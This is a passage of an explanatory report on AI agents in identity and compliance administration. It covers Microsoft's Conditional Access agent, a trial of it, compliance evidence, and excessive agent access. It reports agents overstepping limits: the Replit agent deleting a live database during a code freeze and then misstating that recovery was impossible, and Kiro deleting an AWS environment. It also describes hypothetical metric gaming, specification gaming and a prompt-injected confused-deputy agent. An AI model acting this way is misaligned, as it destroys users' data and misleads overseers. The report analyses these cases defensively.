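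According to Microsoft, a run covers at most 300 users and 150 applications, and only the previous 24 hours. A company that adds 2,000 accounts in one day after a merger would exceed the user limit, so a short list of suggestions wouldn't prove that its policies cover everyone.

The agent also suggests merging similar policies. It considers two policies for a merge if they differ in no more than two conditions or controls, and it compares four pairs per run. But even one difference can matter a lot. Suppose one policy requires MFA from finance staff everywhere, and another requires it from personnel staff except inside the office. If the merged policy keeps the exception, finance staff would no longer need MFA in the office. If it drops the exception, personnel staff would get extra prompts there. Someone has to decide which outcome is better, because the similarity of the policies doesn't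 determine that.

The agent can plan a staged rollout for new policies that apply to all users. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes five phases, starting with small, low-risk groups. The agent picks the groups by size, activity and how often earlier policies blocked their members, and an administrator can change the groups before starting. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase, the software stops the rollout and turns off enforcement.

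The 10% threshold would catch only large mistakes. In a phase with 2,000 sign-ins, a policy that wrongly blocks 150 of them stays under the limit at 7.5%. Those 150 could include those of everyone who runs payroll, so the administrator has to check who is blocked as well as how many.

Customers can also connect the agent to ServiceNow, software that many companies use to approve changes. In this preview feature, the agent opens a change request for each suggestion and can make the change once someone approves the request. This fits the way IT departments already work, but the approver may read only the agent's summary and not the policy itself.

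### Report-only mode

Every policy the agent creates starts in report-only mode, in which Entra logs a result for each sign-in without applying the policy. Microsoft lists four possible results. "Success" means the sign-in already met the requirements, and "failure" means the policy would have refused it. "Not applied" means the policy's conditions didn't match, perhaps because the user is exempt. "User action required" means the user would have had to do something, such as complete MFA.

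Report-only mode is weakest when the result is "user action required". Entra doesn't send the MFA prompt, so, as Microsoft's *Conditional Access insights and reporting* explains, nobody can tell whether the user would have passed. Suppose that 950 employees get this result and 60 of them have never registered a phone. The log shows the same result for all 950, so the 60 discover the problem only when the policy goes live. An administrator can avoid this by separately checking who has registered a second factor.

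Microsoft's policy impact view, one of the places where administrators can review results, covers only interactive sign-ins over at most a month. It can easily miss an accountant who signs in once a quarter or a backup program that signs in automatically.

Report-only mode can also interrupt users, even though it blocks nobody. If a policy checks whether a device meets company rules, users of Macs, iPhones and Android devices may get repeated prompts until the device complies. Microsoft advises administrators to exclude these platforms from such policies. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, concludes that this largely limits the mode to Windows computers.

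A report-only policy does not protect anyone, so the gap that the agent found stays open until an administrator turns the policy on. A compliance check that counts policies without checking which are active would therefore overstate how well the company is protected.

### Microsoft's trial of the agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested how much the agent helps identity administrators. The three researchers, who all work for Microsoft, recruited 162 administrators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and 129 of them reported more than three years' experience. They randomly gave 79 administrators access to the agent's suggestions and left the other 83 without them. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools.

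Each administrator signed in to a simulated small organisation and recorded answers to four tasks in an online survey. They could read the organisation's settings but not change them. Those who finished in good faith earned at least $35, and the top tenth in combined speed and accuracy earned $85.

The table gives the average scores and the time the agent saved at equal accuracy. Each task is scored from 0 to 1.

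| Task | How Bono and colleagues scored it | Without agent | With agent | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge two similar policies | Half a point for each correct policy | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find missing baseline policies | F1 score | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan a phased rollout | Grade from a language model | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Add new users to policies | One point for the right policy and at least half the right users | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
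| All four | Sum, out of 4 | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

The headline 48% gain in accuracy is the increase in score from 1.80 to 2.66, or from 45% to 67% of the available points. Administrators who had the agent still missed a third of the points, and the scoring was generous in places. An administrator could earn full marks for adding new users while leaving nearly half of them unprotected. The score for merging measured whether administrators picked the right two policies and did not account for whether the merged policy was safe.

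The largest gain came from finding missing baseline policies, which are part of a recommended minimum set for "Zero Trust". This approach does not treat a sign-in as safe just because it comes from inside the company network. The administrators had the full list of baseline policies and had to name the ones the organisation lacked.

An F1 score combines two measures of such an answer. Precision is the share of the named policies that really are missing, and recall is the share of the missing policies that the administrator named. The formula is

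F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If four policies are missing and an administrator names five, two of them correctly, precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.44. The average with the agent was close to this, so a typical result in that group was still poor. The average without the agent was much worse, at 0.15. An administrator who named nine policies and got only one right would score the same, although the average could also come from many administrators scoring zero and a few doing well.

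The administrators with the agent took 40.4 minutes in total, 35% less than the 61.9 minutes taken by those without it. The group without the agent also scored lower, so the researchers estimated how long it would have needed to match the other group's score. They fitted a straight line to its times and scores and read off the time at the higher score. The 43% saving is relative to this estimated time, which works out to about 71 minutes.

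This method works only if extra time produces better answers. For missing baselines, the reported saving of 31% implies that administrators without the agent could have tripled their score by working less than half a minute longer, which isn't believable. More likely, time had little to do with the scores on this task, and many people gave up or guessed. The unadjusted 35% is a safer figure for the trial as a whole because it doesn't depend on the line.

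The grading of the rollout plans is also hard to judge. Bono and colleagues say in the main text that 20% of the marks are for the administrator's reasoning, but the grading model's instructions, in the appendix, include no marks for it. They don't report comparing the model's grades with human experts' grades. A language model may favour answers that resemble its own writing, which would help administrators who copied the agent's plan.

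Freelancers working in an unfamiliar organisation probably gain more from the agent than in-house staff would, since an employee may already know why finance has an odd exception. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, cite an experiment in which AI help improved the quality of novices' security incident investigations by 35% and professionals' by 7%. In their own trial of an earlier Microsoft assistant, which had 181 freelancers and much the same design as the later trial, accuracy rose 35% and time fell 30%. This makes the later result less likely to be a fluke, but a weakness in the design would affect both trials. Neither trial shows whether a large company with hundreds of policies would benefit more from the agent than the simulated small one or get worse suggestions from it.

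The trial's most important omission is that it didn't test the agent alone. If the agent by itself would have scored 0.9 on missing baselines, the administrators ignored or spoiled good suggestions, which would favour letting the agent do more by itself. If it would have scored 0.46, they may have just copied its suggestions, which would mean that human review added nothing. The trial supports giving administrators the agent's suggestions, but it can't show whether the agent should apply them unattended.

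The researchers also say they did not measure over-reliance on the agent. A trial could measure this by planting some wrong suggestions among the right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the administrators accept.

### From a control to an exception

Compliance monitoring uses the results of such policies to show whether the company's controls are in place. A control is a measure that the company has promised or is required to take, such as encrypting every laptop's disk. The evidence might be a nightly list of laptops from the device management system. A test checks each entry against the rule, and any laptop that fails is recorded as an exception, with an owner, a reason and a deadline for fixing it.

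Many software companies collect this evidence for a SOC 2 report, where SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) describes SOC reports as examinations in which certified public accountants evaluate controls over customer data. A Type II report addresses whether the controls worked throughout a stated period.

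Software with fixed rules can export a list or run an encryption test. A language model is more useful when the evidence is text, such as when checking 200 staff departure tickets to see whether IT closed each account within a day. It can also investigate exceptions, for example by finding that a laptop failed a check because its owner is on parental leave and hasn't switched it on since March. Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, says in its AWS listing that its agents help companies collect evidence, fill out security questionnaires and prepare for audits.

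### Compliance that machines can read

Auditors have mostly worked from written descriptions and screenshots, which software can't easily test. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language from the US standards institute NIST, replaces the prose with a fixed data format. It has fields for each control, how a system implements it, an assessor's findings and any remaining weaknesses. A program can look up disk encryption and read the latest result without interpreting a paragraph, though the format doesn't guarantee that the result is accurate.

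FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has a new approval route called 20x. Under 20x, providers show that they meet Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a security outcome, instead of writing a narrative for each control. Knox Systems, a vendor in this market, counts 56 indicators for services at the low impact level and 61 at the moderate level. It also reports that FedRAMP launched its current rules on 24 June 2026 and that they become mandatory on 1 January 2027.

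In its *Key Security Indicators*, FedRAMP asks the provider to state, for each indicator, which resources it checks, which checks are automated and how often they run, which checks are not automated, and the current status. AWS reports that automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators in the second pilot phase. According to the audit firm Schellman, continuous evidence and quarterly check-ins replace once-a-year reporting.

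None of this requires a language model. Continuum GRC's *Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes* describes the aim as "machine-generated deterministic evidence", meaning that the same input always gives the same output, which a short script can guarantee but a language model generally can't. Agents could help with the preparation by drafting machine-readable documentation, which Schellman names as the biggest bottleneck for most providers converting from the older route. They could also write missing tests for an engineer to review. Scripts would then do the daily checking without the agent.

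The indicators also affect how an agent should make repairs. One FedRAMP indicator calls for changes through "redeployment of version controlled resources rather than direct modification wherever reasonable". This means editing the file that defines a server and rebuilding the server from it. An agent that edits a live firewall setting might remove a weakness but still depart from this rule, and the next rebuild could bring the weakness back.

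### A false 100%

Suppose an agent reports that 100% of a company's laptops have encrypted disks (the numbers here are invented). It checked only the 900 laptops listed in the device management system, all of which are encrypted. But staff and contractors use 1,000 laptops. The other 100 belong to contractors who never enrolled them, and only 40 of those are encrypted. The true figure is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%.

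The agent's records in this example are all genuine, and an auditor who picked 25 laptops from the list and inspected them would find 25 encrypted disks. Inspecting more laptops from the same list wouldn't reveal the error, which is that some machines are missing from it. Those machines are the ones most likely to be unencrypted, because the company doesn't control their settings.

To find laptops missing from the inventory, someone has to compare it with a source that doesn't depend on device management. Sign-in logs work well because a contractor's laptop appears there as soon as it connects. If the inventory lists 900 laptops and the logs show 970 different ones over the past month, at least 70 are missing from the inventory. Purchase records would miss the contractors' laptops because the company didn't buy them.

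An honest report would state that all 900 managed laptops are encrypted and that the status of at least 70 others is unknown. Even without inspecting those others, the company could say that between 900 and 970 of the 970 laptops in the logs are encrypted, or 93% to 100%. A dashboard that shows only "100%" hides the possibility that some laptops are unencrypted.

FedRAMP's rules address this weakness by requiring providers to state which resources their automated checks cover. The rules also require assessors, the outside firms that examine providers, to verify the "effectiveness, completeness, and integrity" of those checks. The assessor should therefore ask where the list of 900 laptops came from before examining any of them.

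Giving the agent a target makes the problem worse. If its goal is to raise the percentage of encrypted laptops, it can do so by encrypting a laptop or by removing an unencrypted one from the inventory as "stale", which is quicker. Enforcing a conditional access policy that admits only managed laptops is a better fix. It would keep the 100 contractors out until they enrolled, and the inventory would then be much closer to complete.

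### The accusations against Delve

In a 2026 dispute, DeepDelver's *Delve*, an anonymous Substack post, accused the company Delve of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place. It also alleged that Delve in effect did the auditors' work and that the auditors merely signed. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) summarises the claims that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and that drafts contained conclusions before customers had submitted evidence, but notes that the allegations remain unproven. Chio runs a company that assesses the risk of using outside vendors, so he gains if buyers lose faith in SOC 2.

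Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no audit reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the reports. It describes its pre-written board minutes as templates that customers must review and change, and says that standard frameworks naturally produce similar reports. In a video on 3 April 2026, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Infinity Compliance reports that, a day after the video, one founder apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered all customers free re-audits.

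The case is weak evidence about AI agents because Delve is accused of having "little real automation or AI", which it disputes by pointing to more than 120 automated integrations. But a language model would make the alleged method easier. It can write complete minutes of a board meeting that never happened, with plausible names and decisions, so nobody would have to fill in the blanks in a template.

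Delve's point about standard frameworks is partly right, since two companies that encrypt laptops will describe the control in much the same words. But their risk assessments and tests should not be identical. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2, counts engagements where they are identical as failing those standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AICPA now tells the reviewers who inspect audit firms to look more closely where they see warning signs, often by comparing about five engagements, because a single report can look reasonable on its own.

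Customers bear much of the risk when a certification is flawed. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certification. Schellman notes that cloud providers can use an existing SOC 2 report to obtain FedRAMP's entry-level Class A, so an error in that report could also carry over into the FedRAMP certification.

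### Should one agent both fix a control and certify it?

Accountants have long kept the person who does the work apart from the person who approves it. The argument for applying this to AI agents has four premises:

1. A certificate is worth something only if the certifier would have refused it had the control failed.
2. An agent that fixes a control works from a particular picture of the system, including its inventory and its understanding of what the rule requires.
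3. If the same agent then certifies the control from the same picture, an error that spoiled the fix will usually spoil the check as well.
4. An agent that can change both the control and the evidence can produce a pass without a working control, whether through a mistake, a badly chosen target or an attacker's instructions.

A passing result from this agent therefore adds little to its earlier claim that it fixed the problem, and a different person or system should certify the control.

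The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 fixes fail (these numbers are also invented). A separate check that catches 90% of failures misses 5 of them. Now suppose the fixing agent does the checking, and 40 of the 50 failures are on laptops missing from its inventory. It misses all 40 of those and one of the other ten, so 41 failed fixes are certified. A better model wouldn't help much, because most of the missed failures come from the incomplete inventory.

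Defenders of automation correctly reply that independent checks can be automated too, since none of the four premises depends on the checker being human. A person who works from the same incomplete list makes the same mistake. The check does need a different source of data, its own credentials and no power to change the control. A script that compares sign-in logs with encryption records every night meets that requirement. A second copy of the same agent doesn't, even if the vendor calls it an "auditor agent", because it has the same inventory and probably the same blind spots.

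An agent should still test its own repairs. After encrypting a laptop, it should rerun the encryption test, just as an agent that writes a patch reruns the program. The agent can use the result to decide whether to try again, but the company shouldn't present that result to a customer as proof.

Compliance checks also need commercial independence, which separate software does not provide. A vendor that sells both the agent that fixes controls and the service that certifies them loses business whenever it refuses to certify. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) explains that the AICPA sees similar threats to independence when a compliance-software vendor sets the auditor's fee, imposes deadlines or charges the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor can reasonably use the vendor's tools, but should choose what to test and be free to report a failure.

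Attestation is harder to automate than checking because it includes taking responsibility. A person or firm that can lose a licence or be sued by a customer still has to sign. The signer could test the monitoring system rather than inspect 1,000 laptops. For example, an auditor could connect one unencrypted, unenrolled laptop to the company's network, sign in, and see whether it appears in the next morning's exceptions.

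## Excessive access

An agent may be able to do more than its list of granted permissions suggests. For example, a compliance-checking agent may be able to change the controls it checks, even if the list doesn't show this. Agents also often have permissions they don't need for their task. In both cases, a mistake or a malicious instruction can cause damage unrelated to that task.

### Permission, need and reach

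It helps to separate three things when asking whether an agent has too much access:

- Permission is what systems let the agent do directly when it presents its credentials.
- Need is what its current task requires.
- Reach is everything the agent could bring about, including through other systems, programs or agents that act on what it writes.

Excessive access is anything an agent is permitted to access, or can reach, but does not need. The table applies this definition to a hypothetical agent that installs approved updates on a company's laptops.

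| Action | Permission | Need | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install an approved update on an office laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a laptop's log files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read payroll files stored on a laptop | No | No | Yes, by installing a program that reads them |
| Install an approved update on the sales team's laptops | No | Yes | No |

Some excessive access is visible in an agent's permissions, such as the right to delete logs. Indirect access is harder to spot. An agent with no right to open the payroll files on a laptop can still reach them if it can install software with full rights over that laptop. Similarly, an agent that can read every mailbox and open web links can take over the mailbox owners' accounts at any outside service that resets passwords by email.

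An agent can also have too little access, as with the sales team's laptops. This often leads to excessive access, because the quickest way to fix a failed update is to make the agent an administrator of every laptop.

An agent can also reach systems through other agents. For example, one agent might write support tickets, and a second might read them and change firewall settings. The first agent has no firewall permission, but it can affect the firewall by writing a suitable ticket. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) maps such routes as a network. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two exchange messages, provided that the possible influence exceeds a threshold. The company has to choose the threshold. If it is too high, the map omits real routes, and if it is too low, nearly every agent appears to reach every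 other.

Need is the hardest of the three to establish. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the usual definition of least privilege, which is that an entity should have the minimum privilege necessary to complete its stated function. Android phones apply this by giving each app its own storage area. But an agent told to "keep our laptops secure" could need almost any privilege. According to the paper, existing methods can enforce detailed access rules on agents with well-defined tools, but they don't determine what the rules should be. They also don't suit agents that work by operating a screen, browser or phone.

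The access an agent needs also changes from minute to minute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers fit permissions to the current task instead of attaching them permanently to an agent's identity. An update agent might need write access to a laptop only for the ten minutes a monthly installation takes. If it keeps that access all month, it has more access than it needs over 99.9% of the time.

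### How agents end up with too much access

An agent that runs under an employee's account also gets any rights the employee still has from long-finished projects. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that many agents inherit credentials from people or systems. Microsoft advises creating a separate identity for its triage agent, which avoids the problem as long as the administrator doesn't copy the employee's rights to the new identity.

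Broad authorisation has a similar effect. When a user connects an agent to a mail or calendar service, the only options may be full access or none. ASD's ACSC and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are valuable because they can choose their own steps, so a developer who can't predict those steps is tempted to supply many tools and credentials from the start.

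The same paper argues that least privilege for agents has to apply at five levels. Suppose that a manager asks an agent when one employee last signed in:

- Tool inventory: the agent shouldn't have a tool for deleting accounts available at all.
- Invocation: it should use the sign-in search only when the current step requires it.
- Argument: it should be able to search for this employee and not for the whole company.
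- Data: the search should return the time of the sign-in without the employee's home address.
- Delegation: if the agent passes the search to a second agent, that agent should get the right to do this search and nothing else.

Many permission systems can control which tools an agent uses, but not how much data it can reach with them, at least not well. An administrator who removes the account-deletion tool may believe the agent can run only harmless searches, although it can still copy every employee's sign-in history.

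Permissions also become outdated. An agent that checks its permissions only at start-up can keep using one that an administrator has since withdrawn, until someone restarts the agent. The six cyber agencies give a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent with this flaw. An attacker takes over an outside scheduling component that the company connected without a proper review. Because the agent relies on approvals it stored at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

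Sharing a key among agents increases each agent's excess access. If five agents each need four permissions that the others don't, and all use one key, the key must carry 20 permissions, so each agent has 16 that it doesn't need. An attacker who steals the key from the least protected agent gets all 20.

A forgotten agent, such as one left over from a trial, no longer has a task, so all of its access is excessive. The six agencies recommend keeping a register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. The comparison finds agents that nobody registered, but an abandoned agent may still be on the register, so each entry also needs an owner and an expiry date.

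### The update agent and the firewall logs

The guidance from the six agencies gives a hypothetical example that combines several of these faults. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches on company devices and gives it broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch on all devices and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both.

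At least six separate things went wrong:

- The agent could write almost anywhere, although installing patches requires access only to certain parts of the system.
- It didn't check whether the person asking had the authority to order either action.
- It accepted the two actions as one job, even though deleting logs has nothing to do with installing a patch.
- The logs were in a place where the agent could delete them. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments from which they can't write to logs.
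- Nobody had to approve the deletion. The agencies advise holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
- The agent sent the patch to every device at once. The agencies treat this as required maintenance, but an insider who can order it could also choose the moment, and restart every computer in the middle of a working day.

Fixing only one of these faults would leave gaps. A check on the requester would have stopped this insider, but not a dishonest member of the IT group who made the same request. Taking away the agent's write access to the logs would stop both people from using it to delete the logs directly, but an agent that can install software could still install a program that deletes them. To guard against that, the company has to keep a copy of the logs on a separate system that the agent can't reach, which would also help investigators later.

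Limiting the agent to the permissions the request calls for would not be enough, so someone other than the requester has to define what access the agent needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the wording of a task, and warns that a manipulated prompt may call for more than anyone intended. In this scenario, the request includes cleaning up the firewall logs, so a system that relied on its wording would grant the right to delete them.

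### The confused deputy

The insider used a trusted program, which had more rights than he did, to do something he could not do himself. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a directory containing the company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some of its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

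The compiler had a legitimate reason to write to that directory, and the user had a legitimate reason to choose a file name. But the compiler used its own authority to carry out the user's request, and it had no way to distinguish that authority from the user's. A confused deputy can therefore do harm even when its own permissions are correct. The update agent's permissions were too broad, and it also used them on behalf of anyone who asked.

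ASD's ACSC and its partners apply the term to a different invented example, an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. The company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then uses carefully written requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions as those of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

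Language models make the confused deputy problem harder to fix. In the classic example, a compiler took a file name from one known user, so a fixed check could verify that the user was allowed to write to that file. An agent may combine a manager's request, a colleague's ticket and a stranger's email before it acts, and it can't reliably identify which of them led to a given step. An attacker who exploits the agent through prompt injection doesn't need an account at the company.

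### Are these just the old access problems?

Most of the causes of excessive access are older than language models. Companies have long had service accounts with too many rights, shared passwords and accounts of people who left years ago. On this view, agents inherit problems that companies should have fixed anyway, and an agent that misbehaves is no different from an administrator with the same rights who makes the same mistake.

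If someone from the sales department asked a human administrator, rather than the update agent, to patch every computer and delete the firewall logs, she would probably ask why, or at least mention it to a colleague. She knows what firewall logs are for, and she could lose her job. Companies have relied on such hesitation for decades without writing it down as a control. It can fail, because attackers regularly talk help-desk staff into resetting passwords and some administrators are malicious. A current language model might also refuse such a crude request, but it may not refuse a better disguised one, and a refusal does not reduce the agent's access.

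An agent can also cause damage more often than an administrator with the same error rate, because it works faster. Suppose that an administrator makes 20 changes a day, an agent makes 2,000, and one change in 10,000 damages something outside the task (these numbers are invented). The administrator causes such damage about once every 500 days and the agent about once every five days. If only one in 100,000 of the agent's changes did damage, it would still happen about every 50 days. The agent also does a hundred times as much work, but the company has to repair the damage either way.

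There is also some evidence that agents use permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 11 agents and 544 scenarios, in which agents often chose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would have been enough. Six of the 11 did this in more than 30% of cases. The choice isn't necessarily harmful, since a powerful tool can do a simple job correctly. People might not do better, because many administrators use powerful accounts for routine work out of convenience. Still, a company shouldn't expect an agent to ignore a tool that its task doesn't require.

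The claim is right about where the excess comes from but wrong about how much it matters. An unneeded permission does no harm until someone uses it, and agents make that more likely because they act more often and take instructions from more sources.

### The Replit database deletion

Excessive access led to damage in two incidents with coding agents, which write and change software. Both agents could change production systems, the systems that customers use, though neither was a security agent.

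In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using an agent from Replit to build an application for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything, and SaaStr says he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

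The warnings were only text for the model to read. The agent had no need to change the database during the freeze, but it kept all the permissions that let it do so. The application also used one database for both development and live data, so the access the agent needed to change test records also let it delete real ones. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that development and live data shared a database.

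Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit promised to separate development from production databases automatically and to add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. NDTV reports that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund. Replit's documentation now states that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while a published application uses the production one. This reduces the damage an agent can do, even if it ignores instructions as often as before. SaaStr still complained that it had no way to enforce a true code freeze.

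The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then recovered it himself. Press reports emphasized the agent's statements that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error. A language model produced these statements when Lemkin asked what had happened, and they are poor evidence of why it issued the command. Masad gave a more useful explanation for the false statement about recovery, saying that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent therefore had excessive access to live data without enough access to the instructions for restoring it.

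The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives the Replit incident as an example of a "rogue agent", not of privilege abuse. The label fits because the agent acted against explicit instructions. But a company that treats the incident only as misbehaviour will look for a better model, even though a separate database would have protected the records whichever model the company used.

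### The AWS interruption

The second case is more disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The report, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

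Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. In Amazon's view, the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

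Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Both accounts therefore describe an agent that could do more than its task required. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, but it disputed that this made AI the cause.

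The role's permissions and the agent's choice can both be causes. Correct permissions would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment. A person with the same permissions as Kiro could also have deleted it, but Gizmodo points out that no person did. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Outsiders would need the number of mistakes per change for agents and for engineers to test that claim, and Amazon's public statements don't include those figures. Amazon sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to blame the settings, and outsiders can't question the newspaper's anonymous sources.

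The accounts also differ on approval. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. The newspaper reported that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Both statements can be true, because an engineer can approve an agent's action alone or change the default. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder argues that this is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but a second reviewer would be a sensible precaution against careless people as well as agents.

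The newspaper also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. Too little is public about the incident to use it as evidence about access.

### What surveys can't measure

Two incidents can't show how common excessive access is. Companies that sell identity software often try to estimate this by surveying security managers, but the results can look more exact than they are. Suppose 80% of respondents in a hypothetical survey answer yes to "Do any of your AI agents have more access than they need?" A company would answer yes whether one of its 500 agents had too much access or all of them did, so the 80% would not be the share of agents with excessive access.

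Survey respondents may not know whether their agents have excessive access. A manager can look up an agent's permissions but has to estimate how much access it needs, and few companies have mapped what their agents can reach. A manager who has never checked might answer no, while one at a more careful company finds the excess and answers yes. The survey would then make the careful company look worse. If the sponsor sells software for limiting access, it also benefits from questions that produce a high number. A useful survey would at least state who paid for it, how it found the respondents, the exact question and what it counted as an agent.

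Comparing an agent's permissions with its logs gives a better measurement. If an agent has 40 permissions and has used six in three months, the other 34 are candidates for removal. But the agent may still need one of the 34 to restore systems after an attack, if no attack happened in those three months. And one of the six could be a permission it should never have used, as with the update agent that deleted the logs.

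Removing too much access can also cause problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that a method for limiting privilege should be judged by how often it refuses legitimate actions and how much work it creates for users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. A company that removes all 34 rights and then restores them in a hurry during an emergency may end up granting broader access than before.

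### Least agency

OWASP has added a principle called least agency to that of least privilege. TechRepublic describes it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency limits what an agent may do without checking with someone, whereas least privilege limits what it can access or change. The newsletter Resilient Cyber lists the two as separate recommendations in OWASP's advice on tool misuse.

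Suppose two agents have permission to disable employee accounts. One does so whenever it detects a possible attack, and the other needs an analyst's approval each time. They have the same privilege but different agency. On the four levels of autonomy, the first works at level 3 or 4 and the second at level 2.

The repairs after the two incidents illustrate both principles. Replit separated its databases, which reduced the agent's privilege, and added a planning mode, which reduced the agent's agency. Correcting the misconfigured role at AWS would reduce privilege. Mandatory peer review reduces the agency of any person or agent working on production systems.

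Least agency has a precedent in banking, where large payments have long required a second signature. It is harder to check than least privilege. An auditor can list an agent's permissions, but how freely the agent acts also depends on which actions require approval and whether the approver reads the request. Parisel's "least autonomy" sounds similar but addresses how agents can combine and amplify permissions across systems.

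If a company can apply only one of the principles to an action the agent never needs, least privilege is usually the safer choice. If the agent can't delete firewall logs, for example, nobody has to approve their deletion. Least agency is more useful when the agent needs a dangerous permission, such as the ability to disable accounts during an attack, because the agent can do harm even with only the access its task requires.

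## Harmful actions within permitted access

An agent that has only the permissions its task requires can still do damage. One that disables accounts during an attack can disable the wrong ones, and one that closes false alarms can dismiss a real alert. Taking these permissions away would remove the risk, but the agent could no longer do its task.

Sometimes the agent simply makes a wrong call on an ordinary case, which is mainly a question of how closely people review its work. Three other causes need more explanation:

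- The instruction was ambiguous, and the agent acted on a reading that the requester didn't intend.
- The agent met its goal in a way nobody wanted.
- Someone hostile wrote part of the material the agent had to read.

It matters which of these happened, because the remedies differ. Clearer instructions prevent misunderstandings but do nothing about a false log entry.

### Ambiguous instructions

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to "disable inactive accounts". The agent finds 60 accounts that nobody has signed in to for 90 days and disables them all. Most belong to people who have left the company. But one belongs to an engineer on parental leave, one runs a yearly tax export, and one is the company's emergency account. The company may not discover that the emergency account is disabled until it needs it in a crisis.

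ASD's ACSC and its partners say that misreading intentions is a common risk with agents. A new human administrator could make the same mistake, but one with years at the company would know about the emergency account without being told. An agent has only its instructions, its memory and what it looks up.

Asking about all 60 accounts before acting would save little work. A better method is for the agent to compare the plausible readings of "inactive", which could mean that nobody has signed in for 90 days or that the owner has left the company. If staff records show that the owners of 55 of the accounts have left, both readings apply to those 55. The agent can disable them and ask only about the other five, which include the three that caused trouble. This works only if the agent recognises that the instruction has more than one reading. Disabling accounts before deleting them also helps,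 because staff can re-enable an account disabled by mistake.

### Goals met in an unwanted way

An agent can also do damage when its goal is clear but leaves out something people care about. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. They call this specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

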